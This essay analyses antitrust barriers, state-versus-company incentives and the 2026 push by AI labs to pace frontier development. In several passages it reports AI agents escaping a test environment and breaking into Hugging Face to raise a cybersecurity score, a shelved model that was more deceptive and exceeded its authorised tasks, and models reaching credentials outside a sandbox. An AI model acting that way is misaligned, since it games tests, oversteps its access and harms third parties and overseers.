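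A safety argument might not justify such a pact even under the rule of reason. An association of engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings, and the Supreme Court rejected the defence as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI labs, since a catastrophe would mostly harm people who bought nothing from them. A company would still face years of litigation before it learned whether the defence had worked, and possibly triple damages if it had not.

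OpenAI's promise could raise the same difficulty. OpenAI could lawfully stop on its own, but a rival would have to accept its help, and Felstead argues that this acceptance could turn the promise into an agreement to restrict output.

The uncertainty also affects more modest cooperation. According to Just Security, employees of leading developers often say privately that their companies' lawyers are a central reason the companies don't cooperate more. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, but only models already on sale. *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that a later deal to examine each other's models reached the contract stage before the companies abandoned it.

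US law already protects some cooperation between competitors. A law on joint research guarantees that courts will apply the rule of reason to qualifying projects and can limit damages to the actual loss, but it doesn't cover agreements to restrict output. A 2015 law lets companies share information about cyber threats. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024 and have since opened an inquiry into what should replace them. Labs can ask the Justice Department for its opinion on a specific plan.

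*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) describes an antitrust case that four consumers brought against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September 2026. They allege that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, and they rely almost entirely on public statements and press reports. Amodei had written that some safety talks would need a narrow waiver from competition law, which the plaintiffs cite as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs do not object to companies asking the government for regulation.

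The safest legal route is probably for Congress to require labs to stop at a certain level of danger, because obeying the law would not be a conspiracy.

### A proposed exemption

Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) in July 2026. The bill would let companies share information about serious AI risks, including weapons development, loss of human control and AI that improves itself. It would also let them agree to delay or limit the training or release of AI. They would first have to tell the Justice Department which risk they were addressing and how far the restriction went, but they would not need its approval.

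The exemption would apply only if the agreement's exclusive purpose was to reduce the risk. Under the bill's definition, no more than an insubstantial part could be for anything else. A company relying on the exemption in court would have to prove that the agreement met this test. The government could still seek an injunction if it showed that the agreement was likely to increase the overall risk, for example by letting a less careful developer take the lead.

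The bill has some weaknesses. Its section on sharing information expressly rules out price-fixing and dividing up markets, but its section on delays relies on the purpose test alone to prevent them. It sets no maximum length for a delay. Companies might also find the "exclusive purpose" requirement too risky to rely on, since almost any slowdown saves them money. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports an attempt to pass the exemption as part of a larger defence law.

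Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, said in September that he did not expect to need an antitrust waiver (Yildirim 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*). He pointed out that airlines are already allowed to share sensitive information about safety. That precedent applies well to exchanging test results and incident reports, but poorly to an agreement to hold back products.

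### Whether such deals protect incumbents

Critics see the request for an exemption as an attempt by the largest companies to escape competition. Hanley and Rao (2026) call it a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Aidan Gomez, who runs Cohere, a smaller AI company, described it as "a cartel by another name". Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said he was "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an exemption together, because regulation can keep new competitors out. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports similar criticism from the Trump administration.

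The objection makes economic sense. If labs cut their training budgets together, they could save a lot of money without losing customers to one another, so an agreement to slow down could be very profitable even if it made nobody safer. The agreement would last only if outsiders could not catch up, so its members would have a reason to want high barriers to entry. Gomez has an interest in raising the objection, since Cohere competes with these companies, but that doesn't make him wrong.

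Companies that profit from a slowdown may still be acting in good faith. The abundance argument depends on restraint being profitable, and a pause that cost every member money would be much harder to sustain. It matters more whether the companies limit only dangerous work, for a fixed time, and whether someone outside the group decides when they may resume. The Senate bill would make this hard for customers and smaller rivals to check, because it would keep the companies' notices to the Justice Department secret.

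## How the incentives of states differ from those of companies

A slowdown among companies works best if someone outside the group decides when they may resume, and governments are the obvious candidates. But governments have rivals of their own, and the conditions that the abundance argument depends on apply differently to them than to companies. The last column of the table shows whether abundance should ease racing more among companies or among states.

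| Condition | States | Companies | Calms more |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Value of extra wealth | Falls, as it does for citizens | Constant, as it is for diversified shareholders | States |
| Gain without winning | Most of the value of AI used at home | Little or none | States |
| Meaning of defeat | At worst, loss of independence | Bankruptcy or sale | Companies |
| Enforcer of promises | None | Courts, if the promise is lawful | Companies |
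| Time horizon | Decades for the country, a few years for its leaders | Months between models, longer for founders | States, slightly |
| Wish for rank or control | Strong, because rank affects security | Strong in some founders | Neither |

### What a country gains without winning

A government that acts for its citizens should value wealth roughly as they do. In the earlier example of a bid for 90% of a total that has grown a thousandfold, a government with logarithmic utility should accept at most about an 8% risk of failure, while a risk-neutral company should accept up to 44%.

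Countries also gain a lot from commercial races their companies lose. If a foreign company wins the market for the AI service in the earlier example, which sells for 5 and is worth 100 to each user, the domestic developer earns nothing, but every domestic user still gains 95. If Nordhaus's 2.2% held for AI, a country that bought all its AI from abroad would keep nearly 98% of the value AI created there, less a normal return for the foreign developers.

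Foreign technology already accounts for 90% or more of productivity growth in most countries, according to a 2004 survey of the research by the economist Wolfgang Keller.

A government can tax the gains from using AI no matter where the AI was invented. Rich countries collect about a third of national income in taxes, so if a factory uses foreign AI to raise its wages and profits by $100 million, the factory's government can expect roughly $33 million in tax. The government can also charge sales tax on the AI service. China's government seems to value use as well as invention. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for adoption of AI devices and agents to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030.

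Existing taxes might raise less money if AI replaced workers. The US government gets more than 80% of its revenue from personal income and payroll taxes, which fall mostly on wages. If money that used to go to domestic workers went to a foreign developer instead, a government would be unable to tax much of it. Taxing foreign technology companies directly can be politically difficult. Canada dropped its tax on digital services in June 2025 after the United States broke off trade talks over it.

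A country also has to be able to buy the AI. In June 2026 the US government barred all foreign nationals, including citizens of allied countries, from using two of Anthropic's models. The ban lasted about three weeks, but it gave other governments a good reason to want a developer of their own. Export controls therefore weaken the part of the abundance argument that fits states best, because a country's share of the gain comes to depend on the winner's permission.

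### What defeat can mean

Much of a company's value can survive its failure. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt in 2022, it owned a stake of about 8% in Anthropic that it had bought for $500 million. Its administrators sold the shares in 2024 for about $1.3 billion, which went towards repaying customers and other creditors. In July 2025 Google hired the chief executive and leading researchers of Windsurf, an AI coding company, and a competitor bought the rest within days. If a frontier developer failed, its staff would probably find new jobs quickly, and its chips would remain usable.

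A defeated state can lose its territory, its laws and its independence. Fazal points out in *State Death* that half the countries on a map of the world in 1816 no longer exist. Such disappearances have been rare since 1945, and a great power with nuclear weapons has little reason to expect to be conquered today. But a government might fear that a rival with superintelligence could disable those weapons.

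Growth does not remove this fear, because security depends partly on relative strength. Suppose two countries have equal resources, and each country's chance of winning a war equals its share of their combined resources. If the total grows a thousandfold and one country takes 90%, the other becomes 200 times richer, but its chance of winning falls from 50% to 10%.

Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, attributed states' concern with relative gains to their constraints rather than their preferences. On that view, a government that cares nothing for prestige may still worry about a rival's lead if the rival could use it in a war. Snidal, in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, found that this concern obstructs cooperation between two rivals but matters much less when more states are involved. The AI contest between states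 is close to the two-rival case, since most frontier models come from American or Chinese organisations.

Drexler replies in *Framework for a Hypercapable World* that a rival's wealth is a threat only if it is used against you. He expects AI to make it possible to build defences on a scale that makes attacking pointless. If he is right, states could stop worrying about relative wealth. But his *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* puts these defences last in the order in which he expects advanced AI to deliver new capabilities, so states would have to get through the most dangerous part of the race without them.

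### Promises without a court

A weaker country also needs some assurance that it will receive its share. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks why states fight when war is costly and a peaceful division would leave both sides better off. Part of his answer is that no authority can make them keep an agreement. He compares them to two gunslingers who both prefer peace to a fight, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other, and the prospect of future dealings doesn't help because the one betrayed may not live to retaliate.

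Suppose two states dispute something worth 100, each has an even chance of winning a war, and war would cost each of them 10. Each expects 40 from fighting, so both should prefer any division that gives each more than 40. Now suppose that whoever attacks first has a 70% chance of winning. Each expects 60 from attacking first, and no division of 100 can give both of them 60. In Fearon's model, no peaceful division is stable when the advantage of striking first (here 70 − 30 = 40) exceeds the combined cost of war (here 20).

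Abundance can restore peace in this example if war would destroy much of the new wealth. If each side's losses from war rise from 10 to 30, each expects only 40 from attacking, and any division between 40–60 and 60–40 is stable again. Abundance does not restore peace if the prize and the losses grow in proportion.

A state that is falling behind may have reason to fight before the gap widens. Suppose it has an even chance of winning a war now but would have only a 5% chance once its rival had superintelligence. The rival could promise it 45% of the total permanently, and both would prefer this to war today, from which each expects 40%. But the rival could later take back the 45%. With logarithmic utility, having everything instead of 55% adds about 0.6 to the rival's utility, however large the total is. If the rival could take the rest without risk, abundance would give it no reason to keep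 its promise.

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's reasoning to superintelligence and finds a significant risk of pre-emptive war as one state gets close to building it. Drexler shares the concern and suggests that a state that thought it was losing might detonate a nuclear weapon high above the sea near its rival, to destroy the electronics in data centres without killing anyone directly. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes mutual restraint as an alternative to threats of preventive war.

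States can also try to secure their share by owning part of a rival's industry. Norway's sovereign wealth fund owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares. But a state's assets abroad are safe only while relations are good. Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves in 2022.

A company that owns part of a competitor can defend its shares in court, but competition law may prevent companies from signing the contract they would most need, an agreement to slow down together. Governments can legally sign such an agreement but have nobody to enforce it. Some treaties have worked anyway, such as the 1987 treaty under which the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles and let each other's inspectors check. It lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew, accusing Russia of cheating.

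### How long each can wait

Governments should find it easier to wait than shareholders do. US agencies have long used 3% a year as a standard rate for valuing future benefits. At that rate, delaying all the benefits of AI by a year reduces their value by 2.9%, compared with 10.7% for shareholders who want a 12% return. If AI carries a 20% risk of ruin, the government should accept the delay if it lowers the risk to about 17.6%, while the shareholders would need it to lower the risk to about 10%.

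A government can also treat the arrival of advanced AI as one large decision, as Drexler's argument requires, whereas a company has to defend its position with every new model. But elected leaders may leave office before they benefit from patience. A US president who accepted slower economic growth in return for safer AI might leave the gains to a successor from the other party.

### How the two races feed each other

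In September 2026, as staff at the leading developers urged governments to impose restraint, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, he added that if China pulled ahead in AI, "then nothing else matters". The prospect of abundance cannot persuade someone who believes this to slow down, because in their view even a generous share would be worth nothing to a country in second place.

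The US government has been willing to cooperate with China on other matters, where neither country has to slow down. About a week later, Bessent said the US was open to discussing shared risks with China, Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Scoop*. Later that month, President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to alert each other to serious AI incidents, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. In November, Bessent said he also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models.

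According to *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China* (Revell, 2026), Bessent also told Congress that Chinese companies distil American models. If they rely heavily on distillation, they would slow down when American developers did, so a short pause would lose less of the American lead. Even if they didn't slow down, American developers could stop for roughly three months before the best Chinese open-weight model caught up with what they were selling. A longer pause would need China's agreement or a larger lead.

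Companies use the same argument when they want something from the government. In March 2025 OpenAI told the White House that America would effectively lose the race if Chinese developers could train on any data while American ones could not use copyrighted works. In January 2025 Amodei argued for strict controls on chip exports to China. Both may have believed what they said, but access to copyrighted works would have saved OpenAI money, and export controls would have held back Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

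The commercial race therefore helps drive the one between states. American companies release better models to beat one another, which alarms the Chinese government and encourages it to support its own developers. Chinese progress then gives the American government a reason to let its companies hurry. Governments can also increase what companies gain from leading. Goldstein (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, cites a report that Anthropic had placed about half a dozen engineers with the National Security Agency to work on offensive cyber operations.

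Putting each country's developers into a single national programme would reduce the number of racers, but it could also increase the enmity between them, meaning how much each minds losing to another. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, if maximum skill is 1 and nobody knows anyone's skill, four companies with an enmity of 0.5 face a 50% chance of disaster. Two national programmes with an enmity of 1 face the same chance, because the greater enmity cancels out the benefit of having fewer racers. The national programmes would make this race safer only if their enmity were less than twice that of the companies.

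### The withdrawal order of June 2026

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. To be sure of complying, the company switched off both models for every customer, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

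The order was a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that required a licence for any export of the models. Under the letter, giving a foreigner access counted as an export, even inside the United States, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The legal basis was most likely a 2018 law on export controls, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). The Commerce Department had regularly used such private letters to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, but never so broadly.

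Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a way of bypassing Fable's safeguards. It said the method had revealed only a few minor software flaws that other companies' models could also find. Lutnick's letter instead cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere would use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic disagreed with the decision but obeyed it.

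The government lifted the restrictions about three weeks later. DW reports that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

A government can make a leading developer withdraw its best products within hours, but no one can do this to the United States or China. The closest equivalent is probably the American restrictions on chip exports to China, which began in October 2022. Chinese developers have stayed within months of the frontier despite them.

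The order restricted who could use the models but did not require Anthropic to stop developing new ones. It also left other companies' models on the market, so Anthropic could have lost customers to them. A government that wanted to slow the race would have to restrict training and apply the same rule to every developer. The American government could do both, perhaps with a new law, but it used its existing power to keep AI away from rival states.

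### Leaders with aims of their own

One objection to this comparison is that the people who run states and companies have their own aims. A president may care more about re-election or a place in history than about the average citizen's wealth. Fearon acknowledges that leaders sometimes gain from wars that harm soldiers and citizens. He leaves such cases out of his analysis but considers them very important in practice.

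Voters can easily blame a president for falling behind China in AI, but they may never notice a catastrophe that the president's caution prevented. Military and intelligence agencies may also want larger budgets, which are easier to get when a rival seems close. Drexler's *Coercive Cooperation* concedes that political and institutional barriers would hinder states from acting on a common interest even if they recognised it.

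The June order seems to have involved few people. According to S&P Global (2026), a Commerce Department official told Congress in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to. Such a decision should not be treated as the considered judgement of 340 million Americans.

The objection weakens the claim that governments value wealth as their citizens do. A leader who mainly wants power resembles a founder who mainly wants control, and a thousandfold increase in wealth may matter little to either. But the difference in enforcement remains, because a government can overrule even an ambitious founder, while no higher authority abroad can overrule an American president or Xi. At home, voters, courts and a legislature can restrain the president, though slowly, and Xi faces much weaker limits.

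### Chinese developers and the state

In China, companies are harder to separate from the state. DeepSeek grew out of a private hedge fund, and Alibaba and Tencent are listed companies with shareholders around the world. These companies compete for customers much as American ones do, and in 2024 they fought a price war over AI models. But Zhipu, another developer, has taken money from funds belonging to several Chinese cities, and in January 2025 the central government set up an AI investment fund of about 60 billion yuan, or $8 billion. A state body also owns 1% of an important ByteDance subsidiary and has a seat on its board. A 2017 law requires Chinese organisations to assist the intelligence services.

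An AI developer that expects the government to rescue it can keep spending after private investors would have given up, so commercial failure is less likely to remove it from the race. Its managers may also have to pursue national goals that earn no profit, such as using Chinese chips that perform worse than Nvidia's.

American companies are not wholly separate from their government either. In August 2025 the US government took a stake of about 10% in the chip maker Intel. Anthropic has worked with the National Security Agency, and the Department of War designated the company a supply-chain risk in February 2026. The difference in degree is still large, because American companies can sue their government and sometimes win.

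The Chinese government could probably impose a pause on its developers more easily than the American government could. In November 2020, two days before trading was due to start, it stopped the financial company Ant Group from selling more than $34 billion of shares. It would not need to worry about an antitrust lawsuit, and few companies would resist openly. But foreign governments would find it harder to check that the pause was real. Goldstein quotes Anthropic's warning that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos", and concealment is a more serious problem when a government helps its developers than when a company acts alone.

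## What happened when AI companies called for a joint slowdown in 2026

In 2026 the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI all endorsed slower AI development. Most gave reasons, and all then had to decide what to build next. Those reasons and decisions are some evidence of whether the prospect of abundance influences companies.

| Date | Who spoke | What they asked for | Who made a commitment | Enforcement |
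| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January | Hassabis and Amodei | A slower pace, if others slowed too | Nobody | None |
| 28 July | More than 1,200 employees | Government help in building tools for a later slowdown | Nobody | None |
| 12 September | Amodei | Outside evaluators, limits on speed, talks with China | Anthropic, on evaluators only | Its reputation |
| 29 September | Six companies and President Trump | Internal controls, audits and board oversight | All six companies | Moral pressure |
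| 30 November | Amodei | A law with five main parts, including waiting periods | Anthropic, to a 14-day wait | Its reputation |

### From Davos to the staff statement

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January, an interviewer asked Hassabis whether he would support a pause if every other company and country paused too, and he said he thought so. Amodei, who shared a stage with him there, wished for more time than the one or two years he thought might remain before AGI, but he thought an enforceable agreement with China would be very hard to make. If the United States stopped selling advanced chips to China, he said, the contest would be between him and Hassabis, and he was confident that they could work it out. Neither man offered to slow down first, though Amodei evidently saw the race between companies as an easier problem than the race with China.

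In June Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call for a way to coordinate a worldwide pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. On 21 July, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of other companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The agents were trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and said it had forced OpenAI to pause training.

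A week later, employees of the leading developers published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and political tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. They did not ask any company to slow down yet, as Nolan (2026) points out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, and signing the statement committed nobody to anything.

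Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* reports 1,224 signatures a day later. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement as companies. According to figures Mowshowitz quotes, about 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. Musk's company was the only conspicuous absence.

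Support therefore roughly followed commercial position. Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI among American businesses in April, and Musk's company was far behind both. The leading company loses least from a joint slowdown because it keeps its lead. But Anthropic also attracts people who worry about safety, which probably explains more of the difference in support.

### Amodei's essay and his rivals' replies

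On 12 September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the industry had to improve its models more slowly but did not have to stop training them. He wanted companies to take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators to confirm that they had.

The first step of Amodei's plan was for every frontier developer to give those evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that they could check its safety practices, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. Anthropic promised to do this immediately, and Amodei called on governments to require it of other developers. It was the only one of his three steps that Anthropic committed to by itself.

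The rest of the plan depended on other companies and on governments. Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei acknowledged that competition law made some of this difficult and that it would need government support, so he no longer seemed to think that he and Hassabis could arrange it between themselves. Democratic governments would also try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

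He thought some international agreements would be much easier to reach than others, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). A ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, seemed the most feasible. An agreement to test models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself would be harder still. He compared a speed limit to the Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers but left each side with a deterrent.

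*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that his rivals answered within nine hours. Musk wrote "Dario is right" an hour after the essay appeared. Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace the frontier, and Hassabis wrote that night that the direction was correct but the details needed work. Only Altman made a commitment, in a reply reproduced in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026), which was that OpenAI would give independent evaluators the same kind of access.

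Both companies have since acted on this. In October Anthropic announced that it had given such access to six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations, including METR, that let it redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. These promises required little sacrifice compared with a slowdown, but the companies carried them out within about two months without a law or a binding agreement.

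### The White House accord

President Trump initially rejected pacing because he thought it would give China an advantage. Two days after Amodei's essay, he called the whole premise a "sick conspiracy", according to *Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026). But on 29 September he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI and the president of OpenAI.

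*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. Companies should monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, both during training and after release. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, an independent outside auditor should check it too, and an independent board committee should make sure the company fixes any problems. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards.

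Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and a company that broke it would face no penalty. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

The accord includes the outside checks Amodei wanted but not his limits on speed. A company could follow all four layers and still develop AI as fast as its computers allowed, so in Gan's model such rules would help much less than a common limit on research effort.

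### Whether danger or plenty persuaded them

Amodei began his September essay with the benefits of AI, which are reasons to develop it quickly. He wrote that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years and create "a world of abundance and empowerment". He said he felt the urgency personally because his father had died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

He said two dangers had convinced him to slow down. The first was that AI had been speeding up the development of better AI since about the summer, and that this progress could outpace people's ability to control it. The second was that a more capable group of agents behaving as badly as those in the Hugging Face breach could have done catastrophic damage. He thought that within six to twelve months such a group might be able to take over the entire internet.

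The July statement follows the same pattern. It begins with the hope of a dramatically better future, but the signatories wanted the option to delay because capabilities might advance faster than anyone could understand or control. In the comments Mowshowitz quotes, Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that survival required a coordinated slowdown, and a colleague, Micah Carroll, feared a race that every nation would lose. Others looked forward to a wonderful future. None of them argued that there would be enough wealth for a company to be content with second place.

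Drexler's argument depends on that further claim, and Amodei did not make it either. He wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage" or America's lead. So he was proposing that rival companies slow down while keeping roughly the same positions relative to one another. He did not propose that they share in one another's success or that any of them accept less of the market.

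Abundance may still have mattered indirectly, since a disaster is worse if it also destroys a much richer future. The July signatories wrote of wanting "to realize AI's potential", which a catastrophe would prevent. This part of the abundance argument held up best in the earlier arithmetic, where a larger total eased rivalry only if fighting endangered that total.

But the timing suggests that the calls were mainly a response to danger. Altman, Hassabis and Musk were all predicting abundance in 2025, but their predictions did not lead to a joint call to slow down. The calls became much stronger after the breach in July 2026. Musk had signed an open letter in 2023 calling for a pause, but his company was missing from the July statement, and he backed Amodei's call only in September.

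They may also have had political reasons. The essay appeared 52 days before the midterm elections, when Senator Bernie Sanders was pressing for a forced pause and other legislators wanted to act. Berkowitz suggests that putting safety first in public may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms. A company with that motive would emphasise danger in public whatever it privately thought about abundance.

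### Which delays were for safety

Several models and training runs were late in 2026, but not all of the delays were voluntary or had much to do with a joint slowdown.

| Delay | Length | Reason given | Other likely influences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June | About three weeks | A government order | None needed |
| OpenAI paused training in July | Unclear | The Hugging Face breach | It had to secure its own systems |
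| OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September | Two to six weeks until a successor came out | Poor results in alignment tests | The model might have been a worse product |
| Anthropic postponed training its next model in November | At least six weeks | Pacing | Readiness and computing power |

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is the best example of a company giving something up. Reuters reported on 28 September, citing The Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had abandoned the model's planned October release. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety and a signatory of the July statement, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

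Safety is a believable reason for OpenAI to have held back the model, because the company was losing nearly $11 billion a quarter and needed new products. But businesses don't want to buy a model that deceives them and exceeds its instructions, so OpenAI probably had a commercial reason to hold it back too. A company would find it harder to hold back a model that was dangerous in ways customers didn't notice.

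OpenAI's rivals did not wait for it. Meta introduced its most capable models on 12 October, and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. OpenAI followed with GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. Its annualised revenue didn't grow in October or November. The missing model may have contributed, but sales could also have stalled because Anthropic had better products.

OpenAI reported that the replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored about the same on most alignment tests as GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale, but took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. The delay seems to have kept a worse model off the market without producing a large improvement in safety.

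Anthropic's later delay is more directly about speed. On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed a law covering risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing in general. He also announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each frontier model before using it to improve future AI. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) says this period could grow over time. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic had also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

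Outsiders cannot easily tell how much of that delay was a sacrifice. Anthropic may not have been fully ready in November, or may have wanted the computing power for customers of the model it had just released. The embedded evaluators can judge this better if they can see the original schedule.

Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading that day, to $98.85, according to Parekh. If a six-week delay postponed all of the company's profits by six weeks, shareholders who require a 12% annual return should value it about 1.3% less. Share prices move for many reasons, and these had recently fallen below $83, but the rise doesn't support the idea that investors won't tolerate any delay.

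### Whether the pace changed

AI progress did not slow down that autumn, judging by the models companies released. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, on which the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, five points above the previous record. That gain equals about four months' progress at the earlier rate, and Epoch AI found that the score was above the trend. A week later, Epoch AI found that GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly matched Claude's score.

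These results are a poor test of the September calls, because most of the work on models released in November was probably under way before Amodei's essay. Any effect should appear in 2027, starting with Anthropic's postponed model. OpenAI wrote in November that stricter safety requirements were slowing its releases. A model can also become safer without being released later. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox in 3.1% of test scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5.

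Companies' plans show little sign of restraint. According to Basu, OpenAI unveiled new products meant to make AI more independent on the day of the accord, and was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from investors. A few weeks after Amodei's essay, Anthropic told investors it had committed hundreds of billions of dollars to computing power. Spending is only a rough guide to how fast companies are advancing AI, since some of that computing will serve customers or support safety research, but they are clearly not preparing for a smaller industry.

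Musk's company has changed least. On 10 November, two months after agreeing with Amodei, Musk said that the company's forthcoming Grok 4.8 was "not as good" as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and predicted that Grok 5 would overtake Opus 5.5 within two or three months. A company can support pacing in general and still try to catch up before the pacing begins.

The July signatories wrote that competitive pressure kept each company from slowing down alone, yet OpenAI and Anthropic each did so for a few weeks. This is one encouraging result for voluntary restraint, and it fits Fudenberg and Koh's finding that a leader may lose little by slowing down alone for a while. It doesn't show that either company could delay for a year without losing much.

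### The objection that the calls protect incumbents

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic, which was winning the race when he made them. In Karpf's view, Amodei wants the government to require everyone to do the testing that Anthropic already does, which would burden its competitors more than Anthropic. Karpf thinks Amodei's concern is genuine but secondary to his commercial ambitions, because Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling shares to the public. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know that this was "just another bid for regulatory capture", an attempt to shape rules in the companies' favour.

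The companies could also have a financial reason to favor a slower race. Albergotti (2026) suggests in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models* that spending billions to build the biggest model may not be the best sales pitch. OpenAI in particular could benefit from a period without pressure to spend more on training.

Anthropic has partly answered Sacks by postponing its next model without a law or a pact. Amodei also opposes some things that an incumbent might be expected to want. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei says states should mostly be free to pass stricter laws, and that following the rules should not protect a company from lawsuits. But in October Politico published an AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, and it would have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said the wording was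 not precise enough and that it would rewrite it.

### The objection that audits leave speed untouched

Karpf also doubts that evaluators can do much without government backing. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but banks accept supervisors because the law requires it. Karpf argues that evaluators may eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic if they earn a fifth of what its employees do, and may lose their independence if the industry pays them well. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's auditing of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001.

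Even a completely independent evaluator can only check whether a company is keeping its promises. If a company has set no limit on its speed, an evaluator could report that the company was following all its rules while developing AI faster than ever. This applies to every signatory of the accord, although Anthropic's evaluators can now check the 14-day wait.

Amodei replies that evaluators are the key to verifying any later agreement on pace. That seems right, because in Fudenberg and Koh's models companies cannot safely slow down together unless each can quickly see whether the others have done so. Having evaluators already in place would save months if the companies or Congress later agreed on a limit. Until then, evaluators do more to make companies careful than to slow them down.

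### The objection that the delay is too short

Some critics think the companies have offered far too little. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Häggström had read Amodei's first essay as a proposal to slow to about 50 km/h, though he thought the only safe course was to stop. After reading about the 14-day wait, he revised the figure to 85 km/h.

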